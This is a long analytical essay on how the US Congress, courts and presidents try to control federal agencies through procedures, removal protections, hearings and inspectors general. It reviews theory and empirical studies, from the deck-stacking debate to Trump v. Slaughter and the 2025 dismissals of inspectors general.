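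McNollgast base their argument on the timing of the APA. In 1940 Congress passed the Walter–Logan bill, which would have put heavy procedural limits on the agencies President Roosevelt had created or expanded under the New Deal. Conservatives in both parties supported it, and Roosevelt vetoed it. Six years later, New Deal Democrats helped pass the APA, which contained much of what others had proposed a decade earlier. McNollgast think that after Roosevelt's death in 1945, these Democrats expected to lose the presidency and wanted to protect their policies from a hostile successor. They also think that after 13 years of Democratic presidents appointing judges, these Democrats no longer feared how courts would use their power to review agencies.

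This explains why the same people opposed procedural limits in 1940 and accepted them in 1946, which a concern for fairness alone does not. Still, the two bills differed, and the war might account for part of the delay. McNollgast argue that procedures with both a fair purpose and a political one are more likely to survive in the courts and in later Congresses. They don't claim that fairness was unimportant, and if their argument is right, evidence of a sincere interest in fairness doesn't count against the theory.

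Asimow's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that notice and comment gives a law's opponents the same right to take part as its supporters. It is therefore likely to help whoever is best organised when the agency proposes a rule, and this may well be the opponents. If they raise an alarm, the members of Congress in office by then may not share the aims of the coalition that enacted the law. McCubbins and colleagues could reply that mirroring requires a place for opponents, and that stacking comes from more specific devices such as subsidies and the burden of proof. But they would then have to give up the idea that notice and comment by itself favours the intended beneficiaries. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, a study of Medicare fees, found that the agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to the reform's intended beneficiaries.

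Asimow also worries that people who believe procedures preserve political bargains might add advisory panels, impact statements, extra rounds of comment and tougher judicial review to every statute. These requirements would burden the agency and the public, even when the agency had no intention of drifting from its mandate.

### Agencies designed to fail

Asimow suspects that Congress adds many special procedures for the losers in legislative fights, who hope the extra work will keep an agency from doing much. Terry Moe had built a theory of agency design around a similar idea. Wikisum's *Moe* quotes the central claim of his 1989 essay, that American public bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective". A new agency's opponents seldom lose completely, because its supporters need some of their votes, and the opponents can use that bargaining power to weaken the agency from the start.

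In the kitchen example, the chains' allies might agree to vote for the inspectorate only if every closure needs three signatures and a hearing. They might also insist on a small budget. The inspectorate would then close few restaurants even if its staff worked hard and believed in the law. A legislator who didn't know the history might mistake this for slack and demand more effort, even though the obstacle was in the statute.

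An agency's supporters can also weaken it. De Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, contrasts theories of political control with Moe's view that politicians who expect to lose power will try to insulate their policies from their successors. For example, they might fix inspection methods in such detail that a future chief inspector can't relax them, which would also stop a sympathetic one from improving them.

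According to Wikisum's notes on a later essay, Moe was arguing against the 1987 article by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast. They disagree partly about who belongs to the coalition. If the chains' allies supplied votes that the law needed, they were members of the enacting coalition, and the three signatures were part of its bargain. The procedures would then be preserving that bargain, as McCubbins and colleagues describe. But Moe's point still holds, because an agency that faithfully follows a bad compromise may fail to do what the public thinks it is for. McNollgast also accept part of Moe's argument, crediting Moe with showing that groups which support a new law foresee later departures from it and demand protection in advance.

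### Protection from whom?

Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1989 that protecting a law against agency drift can expose it to later legislatures. Suppose the coalition makes the kitchen inspectorate seek its annual budget and approval for major decisions from a legislative committee. The inspectorate can no longer act independently. But if the committee's new members want a strictness of 30, they can push the inspectorate from 45 to 30 without passing a law. An inspectorate with its own income and secure leaders could resist them, but it could also resist the original coalition.

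McNollgast later added this danger to their own account and called it political drift. It occurs when a president or a powerful committee uses influence over an agency to get a policy that differs from what the coalition agreed. If that politician can also block legislation, the rest of the coalition can't restore the agreement by law. Procedures partly address Horn and Shepsle's objection, since courts and outside groups can enforce them against a new president or committee as well as against the agency. But the trade-off remains, because judges have views of their own and a procedure can't protect a policy from politicians who have enough votes to repeal it.

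How much of each risk a coalition should accept depends on whether it trusts the agency or future coalitions less. It can control the agency closely if it expects to stay in power, but may prefer to accept some agency drift if it expects to lose the next election. *Democratic Rulemaking* (de Figueiredo and Stiglitz, 2015) cites Moe, as well as Horn and Shepsle, for the idea that politicians delegate partly to put policy beyond the reach of future coalitions.

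### Protection from dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Limits on the president's power to dismiss an agency's leaders are a structural device of this kind. When Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914, it allowed the president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Dozens of other agencies led by boards or commissions have similar limits.

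President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He did not accuse them of misconduct but told them that keeping them in office was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled what remained of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who exercise it must answer to the president. The FTC exercises executive power because it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court.

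Roberts also denied that protection from dismissal makes an agency independent of politics. Quoting an earlier opinion, Roberts wrote that such protection often leads only to "increased subservience to congressional direction". Horn and Shepsle's argument gives some reason to agree, because an agency protected from the president still needs money and legislation from Congress. This dependence was much of the attraction for an enacting coalition in Congress.

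The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Federal Reserve, which sets US interest rates, is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld its governors' protection from at-will removal because of the Fed's distinct history. The Court voted 5–4 to let Lisa Cook remain a governor while her case continued, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Justice Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule.

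The Court did not settle whether Congress may still protect "inferior officers", who work under an agency's head. According to an analysis published by Lawfare, the majority did not address ordinary civil servants either. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) reports that a district judge upheld protection for inferior officers in July 2026, in the first case on the subject since the ruling.

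Like the court rulings on clean air in the 1970s, the decision changed one part of a bargain and left Congress little chance of restoring it. Both Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, and the dissenters suggested that Congress might never have given these commissions such broad powers without protecting them from the president. The commissions keep those powers unless Congress takes them back by law, but Gorsuch expected that a president would veto any such bill, and Congress would then need two-thirds of each chamber.

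Procedural controls seem more legally secure. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's authority to set general procedures for agencies. Congress could, for example, forbid a commission to act unless a minimum number of members are present. This would give the Senate more influence, because it could leave the commission unable to act by refusing to confirm nominees. Congress could also require more than a simple majority for major decisions. Most commissions reserve some seats for members outside the president's party, so at least one of those members would have to agree.

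Such a voting rule would need careful drafting. If it required two-thirds of the members in office, a president could fire everyone from the other party and leave the seats empty, and the remaining members could then meet the requirement alone. If it required a fixed number of votes, such as four on a five-seat commission, the same dismissals would stop the commission from making major decisions. This would discourage a president who wanted to use the commission from dismissing members, but would suit one who wanted it to do nothing.

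## Did such procedures make agencies do what legislators wanted?

By the late 1990s, political scientists had argued about deck-stacking for a decade but had seldom tested it. To test it fairly, a researcher has to know whom legislators wanted to help before looking at what the agency did. This was reasonably clear for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans.

### Doctors who faced lower fees

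Until 1992, Medicare based doctors' fees on what doctors charged. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare*, critics complained that costs were rising rapidly and that fees varied widely between regions and often didn't reflect the resources a service used. In 1989 Congress ordered a fee schedule to replace the old method. In general, family doctors stood to gain from it and surgeons stood to lose. The Health Care Financing Administration, which then ran Medicare, published its proposed fees in mid-1991, took comments and adopted the final version that November.

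Steven Balla found in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1998) that the agency responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall than to those who stood to gain. The opposite should have happened if notice and comment favours the people Congress wanted to help.

This is good evidence for Asimow's objection that notice and comment doesn't by itself favour a law's supporters, but much weaker evidence that Congress had lost control, as Balla acknowledges. Congress had written the new method of payment into the statute, so a surgeon might win back part of a cut and still earn less than before. A Senate subcommittee also held a hearing on the regulations in July 1991, before the agency set the final fees. If surgeons had already complained to its members, the agency may have been responding to Congress as well as to the comments. Medicare fees are also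 only one case, and the losers were unusually well organised.

### Whose comments change a rule?

Later researchers used larger samples and compared businesses with other commenters. In 2006, Jason and Susan Yackee examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Comments from businesses had an important influence on the final rules, while comments from others did not. Businesses had more influence when they supplied a larger share of the comments.

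Congress seems able to limit this kind of influence by paying attention. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee 2006), a separate study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups, found that groups had less influence when Congress took an interest in a rule, but that the president's attention made no such difference.

Groups get another chance to lobby when the White House reviews a draft rule. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had.

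Maraam Dwidar reached a more encouraging result, described in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019). Dwidar studied comments signed by several organisations, on about 350 rules from some 90 agencies, and measured how much of their wording appeared in the final rule. Coalitions of different kinds of organisation, such as a company and a civil liberties group, had considerably more influence, but coalitions that included businesses or had more money did not. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier findings, because businesses rarely lobby in coalitions and Dwidar studied only coalitions. Shared wording is also an imperfect measure of influence, because an agency could grant a group's main demand in its own words, or copy a harmless definition and reject everything else.

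All these researchers measured influence after the agency had written a draft. Potter's dissertation, *Writing the Rules of the Game* (2014), notes a growing suspicion among scholars that agencies gather most of their information earlier. One of these scholars, Donald Elliott, compared the comment period to Japanese kabuki theatre. A company that has already persuaded the agency has no need to change the draft, so counts of changes probably miss some of the most successful lobbying.

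We also can't judge from business influence alone whether deck-stacking worked. An industry's success in the comment period fits the theory if Congress passed the law to help that industry, but counts against it if Congress meant to protect the industry's customers. To tell which, a researcher would have to record whom each statute was supposed to help, as Balla did for one reform.

### Thirty years of dam licences

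Hydroelectric licensing allows a better test, because Congress and the courts changed the rules for the same agency several times. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), like its predecessor, licenses hydroelectric projects that the federal government doesn't own. Starting in the 1960s, Congress and the courts pressed the agency to give more weight to rivers and wildlife.

Spence (1999), in *Managing Delegation Ex Ante*, analysed two sets of the agency's licensing decisions from 1960 to 1990. Only some of the controls noticeably changed the decisions. Among structural changes, those designed to alter the agency's preferences had the largest and most lasting effects. Among procedures, those that made particular decisions more burdensome seemed to work better than those that made every decision more burdensome. The agency also resisted the controls, sometimes successfully.

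The kitchen inspectorate example suggests why the second difference matters. The inspectorate wants a strictness of 60, the coalition agreed on 45, and the policy in force is 10. Suppose a new procedure adds the same burden *F* to any new rule. The inspectorate's total dissatisfaction with a new rule of strictness *x* is then (60 − *x*)² + *F*, which is smallest at 60 however large *F* is. Its dissatisfaction with the old policy is (60 − 10)², or 2,500. It therefore adopts 60 if *F* is 1,000, but keeps the old policy if *F* is 3,000. A uniform burden can decide whether the agency acts, but only a burden that rises as the agency departs from the bargain can move it towards 45.

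Spence's companion article, *Agency Discretion and the Dynamics of Procedural Reform* (1999), explains how the agency resisted. Congress and the courts imposed three increasingly strict procedural requirements over the same thirty years. Each time, the agency limited the effect by interpreting the new requirement narrowly and using its remaining discretion over the substance of its decisions, so it could follow the required steps and still license much the same dam.

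A statute that controlled more of the agency's decision had more effect. The Electric Consumers Protection Act of 1986 required FERC to give fish and wildlife equal consideration with power generation, and to publish its reasons whenever it rejected a recommendation from a fish and wildlife agency. *Testing theories of agency behavior* (Moore, Maclin and Kershner 2001) examined 933 such recommendations for 72 projects that FERC relicensed between 1980 and 1996. The Act substantially changed FERC's decisions, while the arrival of the Clinton administration had a mixed effect.

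Both events also changed how many recommendations the wildlife agencies made for each project, so comparing acceptance rates alone could mislead. Suppose FERC had accepted eight of ten recommendations before the Act and twelve of twenty afterwards. Its acceptance rate would have fallen from 80% to 60% even though the number of protections for rivers had risen by half.

A later study of nearly 500 licences from 1983 to 2005, *Balancing Environmental Protection and Energy Production in the Federal Hydropower Licensing Process*, also found that legislative and institutional constraints influenced FERC's decisions far more than anything else. So the law could evidently change what this agency did. It is harder to say how much of this was due to procedure, because the 1986 Act changed both the steps FERC had to follow and the goals it had to weigh. The Act also gave the wildlife agencies a formal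 place in each decision. These agencies had their own experts and mission, which few of the groups that deck-stacking is supposed to help have.

### Advisory committees and longer statutes

In 2001, Balla and John Wright studied a device closer to mirroring, the National Drinking Water Advisory Council, which advises the EPA. They found that its membership reflected the interest groups that had been active when Congress debated drinking water. This supports the claim that legislators can reproduce a political contest inside an agency, but it is weaker evidence on whether the EPA then followed the council's advice.

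A similar gap affects research on how much detail legislators put into statutes. To measure detail, John Huber and Charles Shipan (2002) counted the words in laws on Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, across the 50 American states. They found that longer statutes were longer because they gave more instructions about the policy. Potter cites their work among several studies showing that legislators leave an agency less discretion the more they disagree with it.

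Legislators add more detail and procedure when they distrust an agency, so they evidently believe that these constrain agencies. Their belief is some evidence that they do, since legislators have experience of dealing with agencies. But they could be wrong, and a study of why legislators write long statutes can't show how closely officials follow them.

### Do procedures slow agencies down?

McCubbins and colleagues expected procedures to control agencies partly by delaying them. Legal scholars who object to the delay argue that courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements since the mid-1970s that rulemaking has "ossified" and agencies cannot adopt rules the public needs.

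The statistical evidence gives little support to the claim that such procedures delay rules. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, Yackee and Yackee (2010) studied rules from across the federal government up to 2006. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese puts the number at 14,495 in his review of the work, *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012). Agencies finished most rules well within two years of proposing them. After allowing for deadlines, budgets and other differences, Yackee and Yackee estimated that rules subject to White House review moved faster than others, and they found the same for three other requirements that supposedly cause delay.

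The extra steps themselves seem unlikely to have saved time. Yackee and Yackee suggest that agencies give more attention to rules they know the White House will review. The White House also selects important rules for review, and agencies may hurry those along even without review. For the few rules that had already dragged on for other reasons, review seemed to add to the delay.

In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) collected every rule that agencies in the Department of the Interior proposed or adopted through notice and comment from 1950 to 1990. They compared the years up to 1975 with the later years, when rulemaking had supposedly ossified. They found mixed and fairly weak evidence of ossification, and the department's agencies could still issue many rules relatively quickly. Richard Pierce, an administrative lawyer, disputed the study's methods, data and choice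 of periods in a published reply.

A weakness of both studies is that they give a small change in a permit form the same weight as a national pollution standard, and most rules are minor. The counts may also miss ideas that an agency abandoned before proposing a rule because the procedure looked too daunting. Case studies of individual agencies describe such retreats, but they tended to cover agencies that were already in trouble.

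The average delay may not matter much for the theory of political control, because legislators gain little from slowing down a rule that nobody opposes. If procedures mainly delay the rare rule that has become politically controversial, they give legislators time when legislators most want it. The 2010 results fit this reading, but Yackee and Yackee did not test whether Congress used the extra months.

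### How agencies use the procedures themselves

Agency officials control some of the procedures that theories of deck-stacking treat as imposed by legislators. They decide how long a comment period lasts, when it starts and how clearly to explain the proposal. Officials who expect opposition can change the rule to satisfy their overseers, or keep the rule and use procedure to make opposition harder. *Bending the Rules*, Rachel Potter's 2019 book, calls the second approach "procedural politicking". Potter, who once worked in the White House office that reviews rules, told the Niskanen Center that officials there had to stay alert because agencies were clever about when they sent a draft and how they presented it.

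Bernard Bell, in a review also called *Bending the Rules*, describes the three kinds of tool that Potter identifies:

- **Writing:** officials choose how to frame a rule, what to assume in its analysis and how readable to make it. In the 1990s, the Food and Drug Administration presented its tobacco rule as a matter of children's health, although most of the harm from smoking appears in adults.
- **Consultation:** officials decide how long to take comments and whether to hold extra meetings or ask for views before there is a draft.
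- **Timing:** officials decide when to publish a rule and when it takes effect.

In a 2014 dissertation, Potter tested two of these choices on 5,090 rules that 24 agencies proposed between 2000 and 2010. Potter estimated each agency's political position from its employees' campaign contributions, which other researchers had matched to the voting records of the politicians who received them. Potter then measured how far each agency stood from the middle of Congress.

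The first prediction was that agencies far from Congress would hold longer comment periods to give allies time to organise. Agencies can use this support later. In 2011, an EPA official defending the agency's rules before the House cited more than 800,000 comments in favour of limiting mercury from power plants. The average comment period was 58 days. Potter estimated that moving from the smallest to the largest distance from Congress lengthened the period by 3.2 days for all rules and 5.2 days for significant ones, meaning those the White House had reviewed.

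The second prediction was that these agencies would also take comments while Congress was away. An interest group that raised a fire alarm in August would find many members and their staff on holiday. On average, 44% of the days in a comment period fell during a recess. Moving from the smallest to the largest distance raised this share by about 10 percentage points for all rules and 11 points for significant ones.

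These effects are modest. The length of a rule's text, which Potter used as a measure of complexity, made a difference of up to 18 days in the comment period, so the practical need for information seems to matter more than politics. The recess result was also no longer statistically significant when Potter used a cruder measure of agencies' positions, based on expert surveys, though the comment-period result held up. Potter argues that the effects have to be small because heavy-handed tactics would attract attention, which may be true but also makes the theory harder to disprove.

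For the book, Potter assembled about 11,000 rules that agencies proposed between 1995 and 2014. According to a review published by the Cato Institute, agencies finalised roughly 84% of them. The typical preamble, which explains and justifies the proposed rule, was about 6,300 words long. The average was over 10,100 words for agencies that often faced legal challenges.

Agencies also seemed to adjust their pace to their overseers. Potter reports in *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay* that rules from 150 federal bureaus moved significantly more slowly when the president, Congress or the courts were likely to disagree with the agency, and that agencies hurried to finish when the climate was favourable. The complexity of the rules did not explain the difference. So agencies can also use delay, which McCubbins and colleagues described as a control on them, to wait for friendlier overseers.

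### Strategy or good practice?

Bell doubts that longer preambles show agencies avoiding scrutiny. Judges strike down rules that agencies have not explained properly, so an agency that expects a lawsuit has an honest reason to explain more. An agency that wanted to hide something could more easily write an unreadable summary, but Potter found clear signs of this only where courts were active, and the effect was modest. Preambles also grew when the president or Congress was hostile and interest groups opposed the agency. Bell suggests this might be a side effect of preparing for court, because agencies write one preamble for every audience.

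In *Bending the Rules Symposium Response*, Potter answers that an agency trying only to write a good rule would write the same one in any political climate. Potter therefore considers adding pages to satisfy a demanding court strategic, but not sinister.

Part of this disagreement is over the word "strategic", but for oversight it matters more whether the extra pages help overseers understand the rule. If they do, judicial review is working as intended, because the threat of a lawsuit has made the agency explain its reasons. But an agency can also defeat the purpose of the procedure by obscuring its reasons in the extra pages, and word counts can't show which has happened. The findings on recesses and pace are harder to explain as good practice, since a recess does not make a rule better reasoned.

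The theory's predictions also need to be more precise. The dissertation predicted that worried agencies would lengthen comment periods, while the Niskanen Center's summary of the book describes agencies keeping comment periods short under pressure from interest groups. An agency might well respond differently to a hostile Congress than to a hostile industry, but unless the theory specifies in advance when to expect each response, almost any comment period could count as strategic.

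Another difficulty is that Potter measured disagreement with the current Congress, not with the coalition that enacted the law. An agency that schedules its comment period for August may be escaping its mandate, or protecting that mandate from a later Congress that dislikes the law but can't repeal it, and the data fit both explanations. Potter's work therefore shows fairly convincingly that procedures don't constrain agencies unless someone enforces them, but it doesn't show how often agencies exploit this to depart from their mandates.

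Jennifer Nou, another legal scholar, has proposed assigning some procedural choices at random. This would take those choices away from officials and let researchers see what each procedure does. Potter welcomed the idea.

### Hard limits and the end of *Chevron*

Agencies can bend procedures more easily than they can ignore them. Shapiro, in *The Revenge of the Enacting Coalition*, had long argued that control over procedures passes from the coalition that wrote them to whoever holds office later. The first Trump administration changed his view somewhat, because courts repeatedly blocked its policies when agencies had skipped required steps or failed to give reasons. The Supreme Court stopped a citizenship question on the 2020 census on this ground, and lower courts struck down several attempts to delay Obama-era rules indefinitely. Procedures written by coalitions that had left office decades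 earlier still constrained a president because judges were willing to enforce them.

In 2024 the Supreme Court changed how judges review an agency that has followed its procedures but may have misread its statute. Under *Chevron* (1984), courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case about herring boats that had to pay for federal observers on board under a statute that was unclear about who should pay. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and they may consider the agency's view but need not accept it.

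The end of *Chevron* deference probably makes procedure less valuable to agencies in one respect. From 2001, an agency usually had to use notice and comment, or something similarly formal, to qualify for that deference. Now a judge who disagrees with an agency's interpretation will reject it even if the agency's record is perfect. But courts still review an agency's factual findings and policy choices under the more lenient "arbitrary and capricious" standard, and Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion. Within that discretion, the comments and the agency's reasons should matter as much as before.

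*Loper Bright* could help or harm the coalition that enacted a law. An agency can no longer drift by choosing a convenient reading of a vague phrase and relying on the court to defer. But the judge's reading replaces the agency's, and the judge wasn't part of the legislative bargain either. Agencies may also look for other ways to act. In 2019, when the Court was considering whether to end deference to agencies' readings of their own rules, Potter warned that such a change might push agencies from rulemaking towards deciding individual cases, where procedures are less uniform. The statistical studies described here use rules from 2015 or earlier, so they can't show whether *Loper Bright* has had this effect.

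### Which devices have evidence behind them?

The evidence is strongest for requirements that make a particular kind of decision harder to justify and that someone can enforce. The clearest example is FERC's duty to explain why it rejected wildlife recommendations, although Congress changed FERC's goals in the same Act. Court-enforced duties to take comments and give reasons can also block a badly prepared policy, as they did under the first Trump administration, but they don't determine what the agency adopts instead.

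Some evidence also supports statutory deadlines. In Potter's dissertation, comment periods were about seven days shorter when Congress had set a deadline, and Yackee and Yackee found that rules with deadlines were completed sooner. Deadlines may therefore reduce slack, but an agency can meet its deadline and still drift from what legislators wanted.

The evidence is weakest for notice and comment as a way to favour a law's intended beneficiaries. The one direct test found the reverse, and the broader studies mostly suggest that it helps whoever is well organised. Spence's results and the arithmetic both suggest that general procedural burdens are also poor tools for steering an agency. Theory and well-chosen examples are still the main support for using the burden of proof, standing, rules of evidence and payments that help weak groups take part. These devices would stack the deck most directly,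 so the theory's central claim remains largely untested.

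## Did hearings, audits and inspectors change how agencies behaved?

Procedures need enforcing, and Congress can do some of this itself by holding hearings and paying auditors. For decades, political scientists counted hearings but rarely measured what agencies did afterwards. Two large studies have since tried to measure how hearings affect agencies. Feinstein (2017), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, concluded that the effect is sizeable, while Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, concluded that it is small.

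### Four complaints about tyre safety

In the summer of 2000, Americans learned that faulty Firestone tyres had caused more than a hundred deaths. Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to set up a system by mid-2002 for collecting accident claims from manufacturers. In January 2002 the Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the agency's progress, and a House subcommittee held a hearing the next month.

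Members attacked the delay to the data system, and the agency finished the first phase nine months later. They also attacked the agency for missing its deadline for a rule on tyre-pressure warnings. The agency issued the rule that June, but a court struck it down for contradicting the statute, and the agency was still working on a replacement in September 2004. The inspector general had also wanted analysts to check each other's recall decisions, and the agency agreed to this without pressure from the subcommittee. Members ignored a fourth criticism, about cost overruns, and the overruns continued. One member complained that the agency was spending too little.

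Feinstein uses this case to show why the success with the data system proves little by itself. Some problems go away without a hearing and others persist after one, so researchers have to compare problems that got a hearing with similar ones that did not.

### Feinstein's 14,431 infractions

To make that comparison, Feinstein collected 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies from 1991 to 2012 and called them infractions. More than four-fifths came from the twice-yearly reports of inspectors general. The rest came from the GAO's annual lists of management problems and from editorials in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. With the help of text-searching software, Feinstein and an assistant assigned each infraction to an agency and to one of 42 subjects, such as procurement or leniency towards a regulated industry.

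An infraction counted as having a hearing if Congress held one on the same agency and subject within 12 months. It counted as recurring if the same agency and subject appeared again in the sources during the following year.

Congress doesn't choose its hearings at random. It might pick embarrassing mistakes that any agency would quickly fix, or problems so hard to fix that no hearing could help. Feinstein therefore paired each infraction that got a hearing with one that did not, on the same subject and from the same two-year Congress. An algorithm chose pairs that were as similar as possible in nine other respects, including newspaper coverage, the agency's type of work, and the political distance between the agency, the committee and the full chamber.

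The share of infractions that recurred was 40.9% without a hearing and 33.3% with one, a drop of 7.6 percentage points, or about 18.5%. Feinstein also puts the effect at 47 fewer recurrences a year, which is hard to reconcile with those rates. About 236 infractions a year got a hearing, so a drop of 7.6 percentage points would prevent only about 18 recurrences. (A drop of 18.5 percentage points would prevent about 44.) The estimate of 18 seems safer.

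The estimated reduction ranged from 7.3% to 22.9%, depending on which parties held the presidency and the House, although two estimates were not statistically significant. Hearings seemed to work about as well when one party held both as when control was divided. For the most politically contested subjects, such as new rules and the treatment of regulated industries, the estimate was 14.6%, but its confidence interval included zero.

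Pairing can only account for measured differences. As Feinstein acknowledges, the data don't show which problems mattered to donors or were a legislator's pet cause. The subject categories are also broad, so a second criticism of an agency's procurement would count as a recurrence of the first even if it concerned an unrelated contract. An inspector general might also stop writing about a problem because a committee has taken it up, which would make the problem seem to have gone away.

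The result applies only to the kind of hearing that committees choose to hold. Feinstein found that committees held fewer hearings when their views were far from those of the full chamber. A hearing gets much of its force from the threat of a new law. A committee that disagrees with the chamber may not want the law the chamber would pass, so its hearings might have less effect.

### Improper payments

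Ban and Hill wanted an outcome they could measure in the same units at every agency, and on which nearly everyone in Congress agreed. They chose improper payments, which are payments that an agency should not have made or that it made in the wrong amount. Examples include Medicaid payments to doctors with suspended licences and tax refunds that officials sent without checking the required documents. Improper payments totalled $247 billion in fiscal year 2022, of which agencies eventually recover perhaps half.

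Agencies estimate their own rates by auditing a sample of the previous year's payments. Ban and Hill collected these rates for 2000 to 2021 and noted when an agency's officials had testified at a hearing on the subject. They compared each agency's rate with its own average, after removing changes that affected all agencies in the same year.

The rate of improper payments fell by about 0.1 percentage points for each year after a hearing, and by about 0.17 points a year when Ban and Hill looked at individual programmes instead of whole agencies. They illustrate the size of this effect with the main federal highway construction programme, which made $697 million of improper payments in 2021. A fall of 0.2 points would cut that by about $99 million, to just under $600 million.

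An agency's rate appeared to rise by about 0.6 points in the year of the hearing, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. Ban and Hill think agencies found more mistakes because they were looking harder. This makes sense, because a hearing can change how carefully an agency checks last year's payments long before it changes how the agency makes new ones. The later declines also fit this explanation. But the rates come from the agencies' own audits, so the data can't fully separate better measurement from worse performance.

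The main model assumes that a hearing's effect grows by the same amount every year, and it implies a fall of only about half a point for an agency five years after a hearing. Ban and Hill also tried a model in which a hearing lowers the rate by one fixed amount in all later years, and this gave a much larger average fall of 1.5 points. They call their effects small partly because their main estimates are about a tenth of the one-point fall in unemployment insurance that the White House budget office had praised as a success story. The 1.5-point estimate from the alternative model is larger than that fall.

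However, they also used a method that avoids a known bias in comparing agencies whose hearings took place at different times. This showed no substantial effect, but the margin of error was wide. The evidence therefore supports a modest fall better than any particular estimate of its size.

The average rate of improper payments across programmes rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021, although Congress held 80 hearings on the problem between 2003 and 2021 and passed several laws against such payments. The rate fell from about 5% in 2009 to 3.75% in 2013, after an order by President Obama and a new statute, but it later rose again. Two decades of attention from both parties were not enough to solve the problem, though this doesn't prove that the hearings were useless. The rate might have risen further without them, and the set of programmes that reported their rates also changed.

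Fire alarms were little help with payment problems. Ban and Hill found that only 80 of 34,419 recorded contacts between legislators and 11 agencies were about them. As in Prendergast's analysis, people who gain from a mistake keep quiet, and the taxpayers who lose the money don't know which payments were wrong. Congress had to rely on audits and hearings, so this case is close to a test of police patrols alone.

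### Why do the conclusions differ?

Feinstein recorded only whether a criticism came back. An agency can often remove a criticism by changing one procedure, as the tyre regulators did when they introduced peer review, but no single change would stop improper payments in a programme the size of Medicare. The measure can also miss partial progress. If an agency cut its improper payments by a third, its inspector general would probably still criticise the rest, and Feinstein would count a recurrence.

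The cases also differ. The infractions Feinstein studied covered almost everything agencies do, and many were small and fixable. Ban and Hill studied one problem that had persisted through years of pressure, in programmes the government considered at risk. They still consider it a favourable case for oversight, because Congress and the president wanted the same thing. If hearings achieve little under those conditions, they may achieve even less when the president supports what the agency is doing.

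The conclusions also depend on what counts as a large effect. Feinstein was answering people who dismiss hearings as theatre, and an 18.5% reduction is large compared with no effect. Ban and Hill compared their estimates with a total cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. The two results are fairly close in proportional terms, because Ban and Hill's fall of 0.17 points a year comes to 0.85 points after five years, or about 14% of the 2021 average rate.

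Neither study provides much evidence about drift. Officials seldom overpay people because they disagree with Congress about policy, so improper payments mostly reflect slack, poor systems and fraud. Most of the infractions in Feinstein's study came from inspectors' reports, which emphasise management problems such as procurement and staffing. The effect of hearings was uncertain for the politically contested infractions, which are the closest to drift. Both studies also leave out what agencies do to avoid hearings, which might be more important than the hearings themselves.

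### Auditors and inspectors general

Hearings are occasional, while auditors and inspectors work all year. The GAO tracks its recommendations, and its annual performance reports usually show that agencies carry out around three-quarters of them within four years. This suggests agencies take the auditors seriously, but they would have made some of the changes anyway, and a recommendation to write a new manual counts as carried out whether or not staff read it.

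Federal law establishes more than 70 inspectors general, 36 of whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025). In a letter, House Oversight Democrats (2025) claim that inspectors general returned $18 for every dollar spent on them in fiscal year 2024. Cornett (2025), in *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump*, describes a similar tally as "potential savings", so such totals may include money that agencies never save.

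Inspectors general also give other overseers information. In the tyre case, the inspector general's report listed the problems a month before the subcommittee met. Without an inspector general, a committee would have to find the problems itself or wait for someone to complain.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 or 18 inspectors general (counts differ). Cornett writes that, among the cabinet-level agencies, only the Justice and Homeland Security departments kept their inspectors general. Trump cited "changing priorities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal.

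Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, as Government Executive (2025) reported. She reasoned that losing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). The notice rule was meant to give Congress time to object before a dismissal took effect, but the inspectors had already been out of office for eight months when the court ruled.

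The inspectors' offices have since shrunk. By July 2026 the average office in a cabinet department had over 19% fewer staff than in December 2024, and three had lost at least a quarter of their staff, according to *Oversight diminished* by the non-partisan Partnership for Public Service. The offices also issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026 than their average for the same months of 2020 to 2024, according to the Partnership's count, cited by Katz and Alms (2026) in *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*.

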